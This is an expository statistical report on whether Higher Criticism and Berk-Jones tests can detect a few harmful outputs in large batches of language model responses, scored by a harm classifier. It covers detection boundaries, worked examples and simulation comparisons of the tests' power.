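# Whether Higher Criticism and Berk-Jones Tests Can Detect a Few Harmful Outputs in a Large Batch of Model Responses

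## The question, the batch of responses and the two tests

Higher Criticism (HC) and the Berk-Jones test (BJ) are statistical tests of whether a small, unidentified fraction of a large set of measurements departs from the known pattern that the rest follow. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, review uses of HC in gene studies, maps of the cosmic microwave background and disease outbreak surveillance. Auditing a language model can pose the same kind of problem. A deployed model produces an enormous number of responses, nearly all harmless, and an auditor wants to know whether a few are harmful.

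Even very rare failures matter at that scale, and nobody can read every response to find them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces one harmful output a day on average.

### What the auditor holds

Suppose the auditor has a batch of n responses, each with a numerical harm score. The score comes from a classifier or a judge (a person or model that labels single responses) and is higher when the response looks more harmful. Such scores are easy to get. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores alongside a generated response. Angell and colleagues used an automatic judge that scored responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a response as harmful at 0.75 or above.

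If the judge were perfect, a single flagged response would show that the batch contained harmful output, and no statistical test would be needed. But a real judge may give a high score to a harmless chemistry lesson or a crime scene in a novel, and only a slightly raised score to a harmful response. A few high scores among 10,000 responses are therefore weak evidence of harm. Stronger evidence would be more high scores than harmless responses alone would produce.

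To answer the question, the auditor needs the null distribution F0, which is the distribution of scores when every response in the batch is harmless. We assume for now that F0 is known, although obtaining it is a serious practical problem. The auditor can then turn each score into a p-value, the probability that a harmless response would score at least that high. If a response has a p-value of 0.001, only one harmless response in a thousand would score at least as high.

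If scores vary continuously, the p-values of harmless responses spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one per cent fall below 0.01 and a tenth of a per cent below 0.001. In a harmless batch of n independent responses, the number of p-values below a cut-off t then follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability t, as Moscovich, Nadler and Spiegelman (2013) set out in *On the exact Berk-Jones statistics and their p-value calculation*. Both tests compare the observed counts with this distribution.

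Model responses can fail both conditions in that statement. A judge with five possible scores gives at most five distinct p-values, which leaves only four informative cut-offs. Near-duplicate answers to the same prompt tend to score alike, so the count of high scores varies more than a binomial count would. Donoho and Jin note that plain HC can perform poorly when measurements are strongly correlated.

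The standard model for a batch with something wrong in it is the sparse mixture,

(1 − ε)F0 + εF1,

in which each response is harmless with probability 1 − ε and harmful with probability ε, and harmful responses draw their scores from a different distribution F1. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.001 the batch contains ten harmful responses on average. The auditor knows neither ε nor F1, and does not know which responses are the harmful ones.

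A global test uses all n p-values to decide whether to flag a batch. Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags a harmless batch, and its power is the probability that it flags a batch containing harmful responses. The auditor sets a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate tolerable and wants as much power as possible at that rate. The tolerable rate depends on how often the test runs. At a 1% rate, an auditor who tests one batch a day should expect three or four false alarms a year.

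### The average, the worst score and the counts between

The two obvious global tests use the average score and the single highest score, but both can fail. Consider a hypothetical batch of 10,000 responses in which fifteen are harmful and have p-values between 0.0001 and 0.001. Each of the fifteen is suspicious, but a harmless response might score just as high.

If harmless scores follow a normal curve, the fifteen lie a little over three standard deviations above the harmless mean. Together they raise the batch average by about 0.005 standard deviations. That shift is too small to detect reliably, because the average of 10,000 harmless scores varies by about 0.01 standard deviations from one batch to the next.

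Fisher's method, a classical way to combine p-values, sums −2 log p over the whole batch and so gives small p-values more weight. It does somewhat better here, but the total still moves by only about one standard deviation. In *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) proved that this failure is general for normally distributed scores. Fisher's method cannot separate the two kinds of batch, however large n becomes, when the number of departures grows more slowly than √n and each is no stronger than the largest value that noise alone tends to produce. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness in sum-based rules for language model text.

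Testing the highest score works no better in this case. Among 10,000 harmless responses, about one has a p-value below 0.0001 by chance, which is more extreme than any of the fifteen harmful ones. A test on the smallest p-value with a 1% false-alarm rate flags the batch only when that p-value is below about one in a million. This works very well for catching one blatant response, but it ignores the other 9,999 scores.

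If the auditor counts the p-values below 0.001, the total is about 25, with about ten from harmless responses and fifteen from harmful ones. Only about ten would be expected by chance, so the excess is hard to put down to luck. But the count works this well only because the cut-off suits the case. If the same fifteen responses had p-values just under 0.01, the auditor would have needed a cut-off of 0.01, and fifteen more than an expected hundred is unremarkable.

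The best cut-off depends on how rare and how extreme the harmful responses are, and the auditor knows neither. HC and BJ therefore try every cut-off and keep the strongest result. This requires a higher threshold for flagging a batch, because with thousands of cut-offs, a harmless batch is more likely to look unusual at one of them by chance.

### Where the tests come from

BJ is the older of the two tests in its full form. Robert Berk and Douglas Jones, statisticians at Rutgers University, published it in 1979 in *Goodness-of-Fit Test Statistics that Dominate the Kolmogorov Statistics*. They wanted a better general test of whether data follow a stated distribution, and were not concerned with rare departures. Kolmogorov's test, the usual choice, takes the largest gap between the observed and expected fractions of the data below any cut-off. These gaps tend to be largest in the middle of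 the distribution, so the test can miss a small but meaningful excess in the tail. Berk and Jones instead judged each gap by how improbable it was.

HC originated in the statistician John Tukey's notes for a class at Princeton in 1976. Tukey described a young psychologist who runs 250 significance tests and is proud to find 11 significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would give 12.5. He proposed a second-level test: take the fraction of significant results, subtract the expected 5%, and divide by the standard deviation of that fraction. The psychologist's score is −0.43, and Tukey suggested that a score of about 2 or more would be meaningful. The name "higher criticism" comes from a school of Biblical scholarship.

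Tukey's version used a single cut-off, 0.05. Donoho and Jin let the cut-off range over all values up to some limit, usually one half, and took the maximum. Anderson and Darling had already suggested a closely related weighting of Kolmogorov's gaps in 1952. Donoho and Jin applied their test to sparse mixtures and proved that, for very large n, it detects everything that any test could detect, even when ε and the strength of the signal are unknown.

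### The two formulas

Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and write p(i) for the i-th. At the cut-off p(i), the observed fraction of p-values at or below it is i/n and the expected fraction is p(i) itself. The count only changes at these points, so it is enough to check them. HC is

HC = max over i of √n · (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))),

with i running from 1 to n/2. Each term is Tukey's score at one cut-off: the excess of small p-values, in units of its standard deviation under the null distribution.

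BJ replaces the standardised excess with a likelihood ratio:

BJ = max over i of n · K(i/n, p(i)), where i/n exceeds p(i),

K(u, v) = u log(u/v) + (1 − u) log((1 − u)/(1 − v)).

The logarithms are natural ones. The formula looks less arbitrary once one writes out the binomial comparison behind it, which Wellner and Koltchinskii, in *A note on the asymptotic distribution of Berk-Jones type statistics*, take as their starting point. At a cut-off v, suppose a fraction u of the n p-values falls below. Under the null distribution the probability of a p-value landing there is v. The probability that would best explain the data is u. The ratio of the two likelihoods is

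(u/v)^(nu) · ((1 − u)/(1 − v))^(n(1 − u)),

and its logarithm is exactly n·K(u, v). K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here between two weighted coins. Restricting the maximum to cut-offs with i/n above p(i) makes the test one-sided, so that a shortage of high harm scores never sets it off.

Berk and Jones also defined a more exact version. For each cut-off, it computes the binomial probability of a count at least as large as the one observed, then takes the smallest probability. Moscovich and colleagues argue that the likelihood-ratio form became the standard "Berk-Jones statistic" largely because the exact probabilities were hard to compute in 1979, a difficulty that no longer applies.

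HC and BJ are close relatives. Jager and Wellner (2007), in *Goodness-of-fit tests via phi-divergences*, placed both in a single family of divergences indexed by a number s:

K_s(u, v) = [1 − u^s v^(1−s) − (1 − u)^s (1 − v)^(1−s)] / (s(1 − s)).

Setting s = 2 gives ½(u − v)²/(v(1 − v)), which, multiplied by n, is half the square of the HC term. The formula would divide by zero at s = 1, but its limit there is the K of Berk and Jones. Other values of s give other tests, including one based on the Hellinger distance at s = ½.

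When u is close to v, all members of the family nearly agree, because each reduces to the same quadratic expression. They differ in the extreme tail, where the observed fraction may be several times the expected one. This is the region that matters to an auditor, so the choice between HC and BJ can matter in practice, although Jager and Wellner proved that for normally distributed scores every member with s between −1 and 2 has the same detection boundary (the limit of what is detectable in very large batches).

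### One cut-off by hand

In the earlier batch of 10,000, 25 p-values were below 0.001. If the 25th smallest is almost exactly 0.001, the observed fraction is 0.0025 and the expected fraction is 0.001.

For HC, the excess is 0.0015. Multiplying by √10,000 = 100 gives 0.15, and dividing by √(0.001 × 0.999), about 0.0316, gives 4.7.

For BJ, the first part of K is 0.0025 × log 2.5, or about 0.00229. The second is 0.9975 × log(0.9975/0.999), or about −0.00150. They sum to about 0.00079, and multiplying by 10,000 gives 7.9. The observed count is therefore about 2,700 times as likely if the true fraction is 0.25% as if it is 0.1%.

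The 7.9 is on a different scale from the 4.7. Doubling 7.9 and taking the square root gives 4.0, which can be compared with 4.7. The two would be equal if the quadratic approximation were good here, but 25 is too far from ten for it to be accurate.

The chance of a count of 25 or more is roughly one in 20,000. Reading 4.7 as an ordinary z-score, a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, gives about one in a million. This is far too low because a binomial count with a mean of ten cannot fall below zero and has a longer upper tail than a normal variable. Reading BJ's 4.0 as a z-score gives about one in 29,000, which is much closer.

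Even the figure of one in 20,000 is right only if the auditor chose the cut-off of 0.001 before looking. Both tests report the largest value over thousands of cut-offs, and harmless batches produce large maxima fairly often. In Donoho and Jin's simulations of batches of 5,000 and 25,000, HC exceeded about 4.7 in one harmless batch in twenty. So if 4.7 is the maximum for the whole batch, a result that looked like a one-in-a-million event is at the 5% threshold.

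Most of the trouble comes from the smallest p-value. In a harmless batch of 10,000 it is typically around 0.0001, but about once in a hundred batches it falls below 0.000001, and then the first term of HC alone reaches about 10. Donoho and Jin showed that the probability of this term exceeding a large value x falls only about as fast as 1/x², far more slowly than a normal tail. This is why the 1% threshold for HC is about 10. The same event barely affects BJ, whose first term is then 3.6, or 2.7 on the z-like scale.

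Donoho and Jin therefore recommended a variant of HC that skips any p-value below 1/n, which lowers the 1% threshold to about 4.0. For BJ, Li and Siegmund (2014), in *Higher Criticism*, found 1% thresholds of 3.57 for batches of 5,000 and 3.63 for batches of 30,000, on the same scale as the example's score of 4.0.

| Test | Value in the example | Threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
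| HC over all p-values | 4.7 | about 10 |
| HC without p-values below 1/n | 4.7 | about 4.0 |
| BJ, as √(2nK) | 4.0 | about 3.6 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, BJ and the trimmed HC both raise an alarm on the same 25 responses, but the full HC does not unless some other cut-off gives a much larger value.

Trimming also has a drawback. Suppose the batch contains a single flagrant response with a p-value of one in a billion and nothing else unusual. The full HC reaches 316 and BJ about 4.6, so both easily detect it. The trimmed HC skips that p-value, which is the only evidence in the batch. BJ does well in both cases, which favours it for auditing, but two hand-picked cases are not enough to show which test has more power.

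The tests also differ in how they distribute false alarms over the cut-offs. For a batch of 1,000 and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, a test that treated every cut-off alike would give each one a false-alarm probability of about 0.1%. *Goodness of fit tests in terms of local levels* (2016) plots these probabilities for the two-sided forms of seven members of the divergence family. Among the seven, the probabilities vary most across cut-offs for HC and least for BJ.

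### An alarm about a batch

When either test rejects F0, the auditor has evidence that the batch contains more high-scoring responses than expected under F0. If F0 is right, some responses come from a different distribution, but the test does not identify them. Li and Siegmund describe the borderline cases HC was designed for as those where the evidence is strong enough to be confident that some hypotheses are false, but too weak to say with confidence which ones.

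The distinction matters little in the worked example. About fifteen of the 25 responses below the cut-off are harmful, and a person can read all 25 in an afternoon. It matters much more with larger batches and fainter signals. Donoho and Jin simulated a million normal measurements, of which about 1,000 had a mean two standard deviations above the rest, and the HC values separated well from those of pure noise. But of the measurements above 3.5 standard deviations in such a set, about 233 would be ordinary and only 67 would come from the shifted group. An auditor who treated each of these as a harmful response would be wrong more than three times out of four, and would still miss over 900 of the harmful ones.

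Other methods are designed to identify individual items. The best known is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of mistakes among the items it selects. When signals are both rare and weak, it stays within that limit by selecting almost nothing. An auditor may then know that something is wrong with a batch without being able to identify any single response responsible.

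An alarm can justify a decision about the batch as a whole, such as delaying a release, drawing a larger sample or paying for human review. The cut-off at which HC or BJ reached its maximum gives reviewers a sensible place to start reading. The absence of an alarm justifies less, because a batch will usually pass if it contains too few harmful responses or if their scores are too similar to those of harmless ones.

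## What theory says about how rare and how faint a signal can be

For normally distributed scores, statisticians know how rare and faint harmful responses in a very large batch can be before HC and BJ miss them. No other test can detect harmful responses beyond that limit.

### The model and the boundary

In the simplest sparse mixture, harmless scores follow a standard normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow the same curve moved up by μ. If ε and μ stayed fixed, a large enough batch would make detection easy, and the limit would reveal nothing about hard cases. The theory therefore makes harmful responses rarer as n grows and lets the shift grow only slowly:

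ε = n^(−β), μ = √(2r log n).

The exponent β measures rarity. At β = 1/2 the batch contains about √n harmful responses, and at β = 1 it contains about one. The number r measures signal strength. The largest of n harmless scores is typically close to √(2 log n), which is about 5.3 for a million responses. At r = 1 an average harmful response therefore scores about as high as the highest harmless one, and at smaller r its score falls within the range of harmless scores.

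The detection boundary is

r = β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4,

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β between 3/4 and 1.

If r is above this line, some test has a false-alarm rate and a probability of missing the harmful responses that both shrink to zero as n grows. If r is below it, the two error probabilities of every test add up to 1 in the limit, so an auditor could do equally well by flagging batches at random. Yuri Ingster proved this first, and Jiashun Jin found it independently.

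The formulas are easier to read in terms of the number of harmful responses, k = nε. The shift μ must exceed

√(2 log(√n/k)), for k between n^(1/4) and √n,

√(2 log n) − √(2 log k), for k below n^(1/4).

For a million responses, n^(1/4) is about 32 and √n is 1,000.

### Why no test works below the line

If the auditor knew both ε and μ, the best test would be the likelihood ratio test, which compares how probable the whole batch is under the mixture and under the null distribution. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other test has a smaller sum of the two error probabilities, so if this test fails, every test fails, including those that don't use ε and μ.

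Each response contributes a factor 1 + ε(L − 1) to the likelihood ratio. Here L = exp(μx − μ²/2) is how many times as likely a score x is for a harmful response as for a harmless one. The question is whether n such factors add up to anything. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, answer it with the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions p and q are:

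H² = ∫ (√p − √q)².

If the responses are independent and the squared Hellinger distance for one response is H², the distance for a batch of n responses is 2 − 2(1 − H²/2)^n. This stays near 0 when H² is much smaller than 1/n, so batches with and without harmful outputs are almost impossible to distinguish. It approaches its maximum of 2 when H² is much larger than 1/n, and the likelihood ratio can then tell them apart.

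It remains to find H² for the sparse mixture. Take scores near u√(2 log n). Ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of n, a fraction n^(−u²) of harmless responses score there, and L equals n^(2u√r − r). Where εL is small, such scores add about (εL)² to H², again ignoring constants. Multiplying by the fraction of scores gives

n^(2(2u√r − r − β) − u²).

This is largest at u = 2√r, where it equals n^(2r − 2β). This maximum exceeds 1/n exactly when r > β − 1/2, which is the first branch of the boundary.

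For β above 3/4 the calculation changes, because εL is no longer small at u = 2√r. The result now depends on the scores where εL reaches 1, which means a response with that score is about as likely to be harmful as harmless. This happens at u = (β + r)/(2√r). Those scores contribute more than 1/n only if u is below 1, which is equivalent to √r > 1 − √(1 − β), the second branch.

### Why trying every cut-off works above it

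The likelihood ratio test requires β and r, which no auditor knows. Donoho and Jin point out that the test may fail if the auditor guesses them wrongly. Estimating ε and μ from the data first does not easily solve this problem, because the maximised likelihood ratio tends to infinity even when every measurement is ordinary.

Counting avoids the problem. Consider the number of scores above a cut-off √(2q log n), with the cut-off above μ. About n^(1−q) harmless responses exceed it, so chance moves the count by roughly n^((1−q)/2). About n^(1 − β − (√q − √r)²) harmful responses exceed it too. Dividing the second figure by the chance variation gives the excess in standard deviations:

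n^((1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²).

If the exponent is positive for some q up to 1, the excess grows without limit. For r below 1/4, the best choice is q = 4r, and the exponent is r − (β − 1/2). For larger r, the best choice is q = 1, which puts the cut-off close to the highest harmless scores, and the exponent is (1 − β) − (1 − √r)². Setting these two expressions to zero gives the two branches of the boundary again, so a simple count at the right cut-off succeeds wherever the likelihood ratio test does.

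HC does not require choosing the right cut-off in advance, because it takes the maximum over all of them. Donoho and Jin proved that this weakens the test very little in the limit. In a harmless batch, the HC maximum grows like √(2 log log n), which is 2.3 for a million responses and only 2.5 for ten billion. Any positive power of n eventually exceeds it. Statisticians call such a test adaptive because it reaches the boundary for every β and r at once.

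For faint signals, the theory puts the best cut-off at 2μ, even though harmful scores cluster around μ. Suppose that 500 of a million responses are harmful and μ is 2.5. A cut-off at 2.5 catches half of the harmful responses along with about 6,200 harmless ones, and the excess is 3.1 standard deviations. A cut-off at 4.0 catches only about 33 harmful responses, but with just 32 harmless ones, and the excess rises to 5.9. The excess is still 5.8 with a cut-off at 5.0, so the test does not depend on choosing one exact value.

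Donoho and Jin first show that BJ never exceeds half the square of HC, so it stays small in harmless batches. When the harmful responses are faint, the ratio of observed to expected counts at the best cut-offs is close to 1, and BJ is almost exactly half the square of HC. When they are stronger, the observed count is many times the expected count, and BJ grows like the observed count multiplied by a logarithm. In both cases BJ grows faster than its threshold, so it has the same detection boundary as HC.

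Donoho and Jin also note, in HC's favour, that it grows faster than BJ for the stronger signals. This is a weak advantage, because an auditor cares about how often each test fails to reach its threshold, and raising a statistic that is already far above the threshold does little to change that.

### When harmful responses outnumber √n

Once ε exceeds n^(−1/2), there are enough harmful responses to move the batch average, and the problem becomes much easier. Theorists therefore study shifts that shrink as the batch grows, μ = n^(−r). The average of n scores has a chance variation of 1/√n, and the harmful responses move it by εμ, so detection is possible when r is below 1/2 − β. Cai and Wu report that HC also reaches this limit in the normal model, so an auditor does not have to choose between HC and the average in advance.

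For a million responses, this case begins at 1,000 harmful ones. If 10,000 are harmful, or 1%, a shift of only 0.3 standard deviations in their scores moves the overall average by 0.003, three times its chance variation. A classifier that ranks a harmful response above a harmless one only 58% of the time would be good enough to detect them.

But a result like this depends on an accurate null distribution, F0. If the auditor's estimate of the average harmless score is off by 0.003, a harmless batch looks the same as one with 10,000 harmful responses. In this range, small errors in F0 matter more than the choice of test.

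### What the boundary means for a million responses

In the normal model, μ determines the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a familiar measure of classifier quality. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect classifier. In terms of μ, the AUC is Φ(μ/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

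The largest score gives a useful comparison. Donoho and Jin showed that a test on it alone needs r above (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β, including those below 3/4, where the best tests need less. For a batch of one million, the limits are:

| Harmful responses | Shift μ needed by HC or BJ | AUC | Shift μ needed by the largest score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.94 | 2.2 | 0.94 |
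| 10 | 3.1 | 0.99 | 3.1 | 0.99 |

Trying every cut-off helps most when the harmful responses are many and faint. With 500 harmful responses, it lowers the required AUC from 0.89 to 0.80. With 100 the gain is slight, and with ten there is none, because the evidence is then in the very highest scores anyway. A single harmful response would need a shift of about 5.3.

A larger batch makes the same rate of harm easier to detect. At 100 harmful responses per million, the required shift falls from 2.1 with one million responses to 1.8 with four million and 1.2 with 25 million. An auditor can therefore partly compensate for a mediocre classifier by scoring more responses.

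These figures are limits for growing n, and a real batch of a million needs stronger signals. In the first row, with a shift of 1.2, the best cut-off is near 2.4. The harmful responses add about 53 to the number of scores above that cut-off, while chance alone moves the number by about 90, so no test would do well. If scores are close to normal and a classifier's AUC is well below the listed value, no test can detect the harmful responses reliably. The boundary is a poor guide to what will succeed, because errors near it shrink slowly as n grows, as exact calculations at real batch sizes confirm.

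The boundary also doesn't show how fast a successful test's errors vanish. *Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2015) analyses false alarms and misses separately, since the two can shrink at different rates and an auditor may tolerate more of one than the other.

### Scores that do not follow a normal curve

The AUC column depends on the normal model, and without that model AUC says little about detectability. Consider two hypothetical classifiers:

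- One gives its top score to 0.1% of harmless responses and 60% of harmful ones, and the same low score to everything else. Its AUC is 0.80. In a million responses about 1,000 harmless ones get the top score, give or take 32, so around 200 harmful responses produce an excess of four standard deviations.
- The other gives every harmful response a p-value somewhere between 0 and 0.1, evenly spread. Its AUC is 0.95. But 100,000 harmless responses also fall below 0.1, give or take 300, and the auditor needs over 1,300 harmful responses for the same excess.

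The classifier with the better AUC needs over six times as many harmful responses for detection. Detection depends on how much more common harmful responses are than harmless ones in the extreme tail, while AUC mostly reflects the middle of the distribution.

Cai and Wu's general result makes this precise. Look at p-values near n^(−s), and suppose that a harmful response is n^γ(s) times as likely to land there as a harmless one. The rarest detectable signal, under some regularity conditions, then has

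β* = 1/2 + max over s of (γ(s) − s + min(s, 1)/2),

or β* = 1/2 if the maximum is negative. Detection is possible when β is below β*. For p-values larger than 1/n, the formula asks whether the extra harmful responses outnumber the chance variation in the count. For smaller p-values, where harmless responses hardly ever appear, it asks only whether at least one harmful response does. HC looks for exactly this kind of excess, and Cai and Wu proved that it reaches β* for normal noise and a wide range of harmful distributions.

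Their paper left open whether BJ and its relatives do the same. Kotekal (2021) reports in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* that Marc Ditzhaus later proved this, under technical conditions, for the whole family of tests that Jager and Wellner described.

If the likelihood ratio is bounded, the formula gives γ(s) = 0 and β* = 1/2, so the number of harmful responses needed for detection grows like √n. This applies to any fixed judge with only a few possible scores, all of which harmless responses can also receive. The classifier with an AUC of 0.80 needs about 200 harmful responses in a million and about 2,000 in a hundred million. The detectable rate falls tenfold, but a fixed number of harmful responses becomes harder to detect as the batch grows. With this classifier, ten harmful responses would be detectable in a batch of 1,000 but not in a batch of a million. Finer scores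 help only if they separate the most suspicious harmless responses from the harmful ones.

Harmful responses also vary in signal strength, but the normal model gives them all the same μ. Cai and Wu found that when strengths vary over a bounded range, the boundary depends only on the strongest signals, however uncommon they are. An auditor should not rely too much on this finding, because if 1% of harmful responses are blatant and the batch contains 100 harmful responses, the result depends on a single response. Cai and Wu also note that the full distribution of strengths may affect how quickly the errors vanish.

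More variation among harmful scores generally makes detection easier. Cai, Jeng and Jin worked out the detection boundary when harmful scores have their own variance σ², and Cai and Wu's formula reproduces it. For 100 harmful responses in a million, the required shift is 2.1 when σ² is 1, 1.5 when σ² is 1.5, and 2.6 when σ² is 0.5. At σ² = 3 the required shift reaches zero, so harmful responses can be detectable from their extreme scores even if their average score is the same as that of harmless ones.

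The detection boundary also depends on the shape of the tail of the harmless scores. Donoho and Jin worked out the boundary for the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially and so produce more extreme values than a normal curve. With 500 harmful responses in a million, HC needs a shift of about 1.4 times the scale of the distribution, while a test on the largest score needs about 7.6 times. When harmless responses often receive extreme scores, the highest score is a very poor indicator of whether harmful ones are present, and the case for trying every cut-off is much stronger than under the normal curve.

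All these results assume that F0 is known, a point Arias-Castro and Wang (2013) stress when they survey earlier work in *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*. They found an optimal test that requires only that the null distribution be symmetric, because the lower tail then shows what the upper tail should look like. Harm scores seldom meet this condition because most harmless responses score near the bottom of the scale, so the lower tail gives no information about the upper one.

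### Where Higher Criticism falls short of the best test

HC is optimal when responses are independent and equally informative, and when nothing but the score distinguishes them. Before 2021, statisticians could show that HC fails in some region only by showing that every test fails there. Donoho and Kipnis (2021), in *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism*, proved HC's failure directly. They compare two batches with the same p-values except at a few random positions, where the second batch has signals. When the signals are weak enough, their p-values are not among the very smallest and are too thinly spread to raise the HC maximum noticeably. This argument works even where another test would succeed.

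Their clearest example involves signals that come in groups. Suppose each row of a table holds k measurements, and a signal that affects one affects the whole row. HC applied to the separate measurements ignores this grouping. Adding up each row first and applying HC to the totals reduces the required r by a factor of k. In an audit, if harmful conversations tend to be harmful throughout, adding up the scores of four responses from each conversation halves the shift that each response needs, provided the scores within a harmless conversation are independent.

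Donoho and Kipnis's second example appears to be mistaken. They state that HC misses a tiny upward shift in every ordinary measurement, while the sum of squared measurements detects it. If a million normal scores each shift up by 0.01, the number of p-values below 0.1 rises by about 1,750, or nearly six standard deviations, and HC checks that cut-off. The sum of squares moves by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. HC is therefore sensitive to a slight drift of the whole batch, which is a problem for an auditor because a drift in harmless scores then sets off an alarm about harm.

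HC also loses power when some items carry more information than others. Chan (2023), in *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting*, studied how to compare two frequency tables, where smaller differences can be detected in cells with large total counts. Plain HC is not optimal here because it mixes informative cells with uninformative ones. Chan restores optimality by computing HC only on cells above a minimum count and taking the largest result over all minimum counts.

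The gain from thresholding can be moderate. In one of Chan's cases, with a million cells of about seven observations each, the formulas give a limit of roughly 57 altered cells for plain HC and 32 for the thresholded version. An auditor might similarly test only the responses that a classifier can judge well, for example by leaving out very short ones, although Chan did not study text.

Reducing each response to one number can also lose information. A classifier may score the same response separately for violence, fraud and self-harm, and an unusual combination of scores may indicate harm better than any single score. Kotekal extended Cai and Wu's boundary to such multivariate measurements. The boundary depends on how rarely a harmless response produces a likelihood ratio as large as n^t, for each t. Under a condition that Kotekal derives, applying HC to the likelihood ratios reaches this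 boundary even when ε is unknown. But this generally requires knowing both F0 and F1, and an auditor who does not know what kind of harm to expect does not know F1.

### Knowing that harm exists without knowing where

Identifying which responses are harmful requires a stronger signal than detecting that some are. Suppose the auditor selects every score above √(2q log n). This catches nearly all harmful responses if q is below r, but it also selects about n^(1−q) harmless ones. For most of the selected responses to be harmful, n^(1−q) must be smaller than the number of harmful responses, n^(1−β), so q must exceed β. Both conditions can hold only if r is greater than β.

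Finding most of the harmful responses in a batch of a million therefore requires a shift of about 3.9 if there are 500, 4.3 if there are 100 and 4.8 if there are ten. The corresponding limits for detection were 1.2, 2.1 and 3.1. For shifts between the two limits, an auditor can learn that a batch contains harmful responses but cannot pick most of them out by score.

In part of that range, the auditor can still identify a few of the harmful responses. Once the shift passes the limit for the largest score, harmful responses begin to fill the top of the ranking. Below that limit, even the top scores are no more suspicious than chance would make them. Donoho and Jin proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which selects individual items, has the same limit as the largest score. HC can detect fainter signals than this procedure only when β is below 3/4, which in a batch of a million means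 more than about 32 harmful responses.

In the example of 500 harmful responses with a shift of 2.5, the signal is strong enough to identify a few of the harmful responses but not most of them. HC would usually detect that some are present. About 65 responses score above 4.0, and roughly half are harmful, so a reviewer who reads them will quickly find real cases. The other 467 or so harmful responses are much harder to find. To find half of the 500, the reviewer would have to read everything above 2.5, about 6,450 responses, of which one in 26 is harmful.

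In this theory, "not identifiable" means not identifiable from the scores. An auditor can also read the responses, and a careful reader may recognise harm that the classifier scored only slightly above average. In the example, though, only one response in 2,000 is harmful, and few auditors would read that many without an alarm.

After an alarm, an auditor can also roughly estimate how many responses are harmful. The excess above 2.5 is about 247 responses, with a chance variation of about 80, which suggests that the batch contains at least a hundred harmful responses, though nobody can identify them. Donoho and Jin describe a more careful estimator of ε that Cai, Jin and Low developed from HC for very small fractions. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how well the auditor knows F0. It could help an auditor compare two versions of a model, but would be of little use to a developer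 who needs examples of the failure to fix it.

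## What exact calculations and simulations show at real sample sizes

In batches of a few hundred to a million responses, HC and BJ can differ greatly in power, even though they share a detection boundary. BJ is usually the better choice. HC does slightly better when a batch contains only a handful of strong signals, but in that case a test on the smallest p-value does about as well. All comparisons here assume independent scores and a known null distribution.

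### Power in simulated batches

Li and Siegmund mixed ordinary normal scores with a small fraction of shifted ones and counted how often each test detected the shifted scores. They ran most settings 10,000 times, and some of the larger batches 1,000 times. The table gives power in per cent for nine of their eleven settings. The last column, calculated separately for the same settings, gives the power of the Bonferroni test, which flags a batch when its smallest p-value is below the false-alarm rate divided by n.

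| Batch size | False-alarm rate | Shifted scores (average number) | Average shift | HC | HC without p-values below 1/n | BJ | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 4 | 4.0 | 91 | 51 | 87 | 90 |
| 400 | 5% | 40 | 1.5 | 54 | 73 | 76 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5 | 4.0 | 85 | 43 | 81 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 80 | 1.5 | 19 | 81 | 82 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 5.0 | 67 | 4 | 60 | 66 |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15 | 3.0 | 53 | 55 | 62 | 46 |
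| 5,000 | 1% | 400 | 1.0 | 5 | 74 | 81 | 5 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 30 | 3.0 | 51 | 65 | 66 | 43 |
| 30,000 | 1% | 150 | 2.0 | 17 | 68 | 68 | 15 |

HC beats BJ by at most seven percentage points, while BJ beats HC by as much as 76. At false-alarm rates of 1% and below, HC is never more than eight points better than Bonferroni, so an auditor gains little from the additional cut-offs HC checks. Trimmed HC nearly matches BJ when there are many signals but does badly when there are few.

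*The average likelihood ratio for large-scale multiple testing and detecting sparse mixtures* (Walther, 2013) compares the two tests in simulated batches of 10,000 and one million, at a 5% false-alarm rate and with signals somewhat above the detection boundary. HC had more power when the rarity exponent β was above about 3/4, which means fewer than about ten signals in 10,000 or 32 in a million. BJ had more power when signals were more common than that. Li and Siegmund's results fit this pattern, since HC beats BJ only in their settings with five signals or fewer.

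Over much of the range, both tests had low power even with a million scores, although in theory all of these signals become detectable as n grows. The difference in power between HC and BJ was also larger than the power gained by making the batch a hundred times bigger. Walther concluded that the asymptotic theory is little help for batches of up to at least a million, and that simulation is a better guide.

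For 100 harmful responses in a million, the boundary lies at a shift of 2.1, but a rough calculation puts the shift BJ needs to detect them about half the time, at a 1% false-alarm rate, at about 3.1. At that shift, about eight of the 100 score above 4.5 standard deviations, along with three or four harmless responses. The auditor therefore needs a classifier with an AUC of about 0.99, rather than the 0.94 the boundary suggests.

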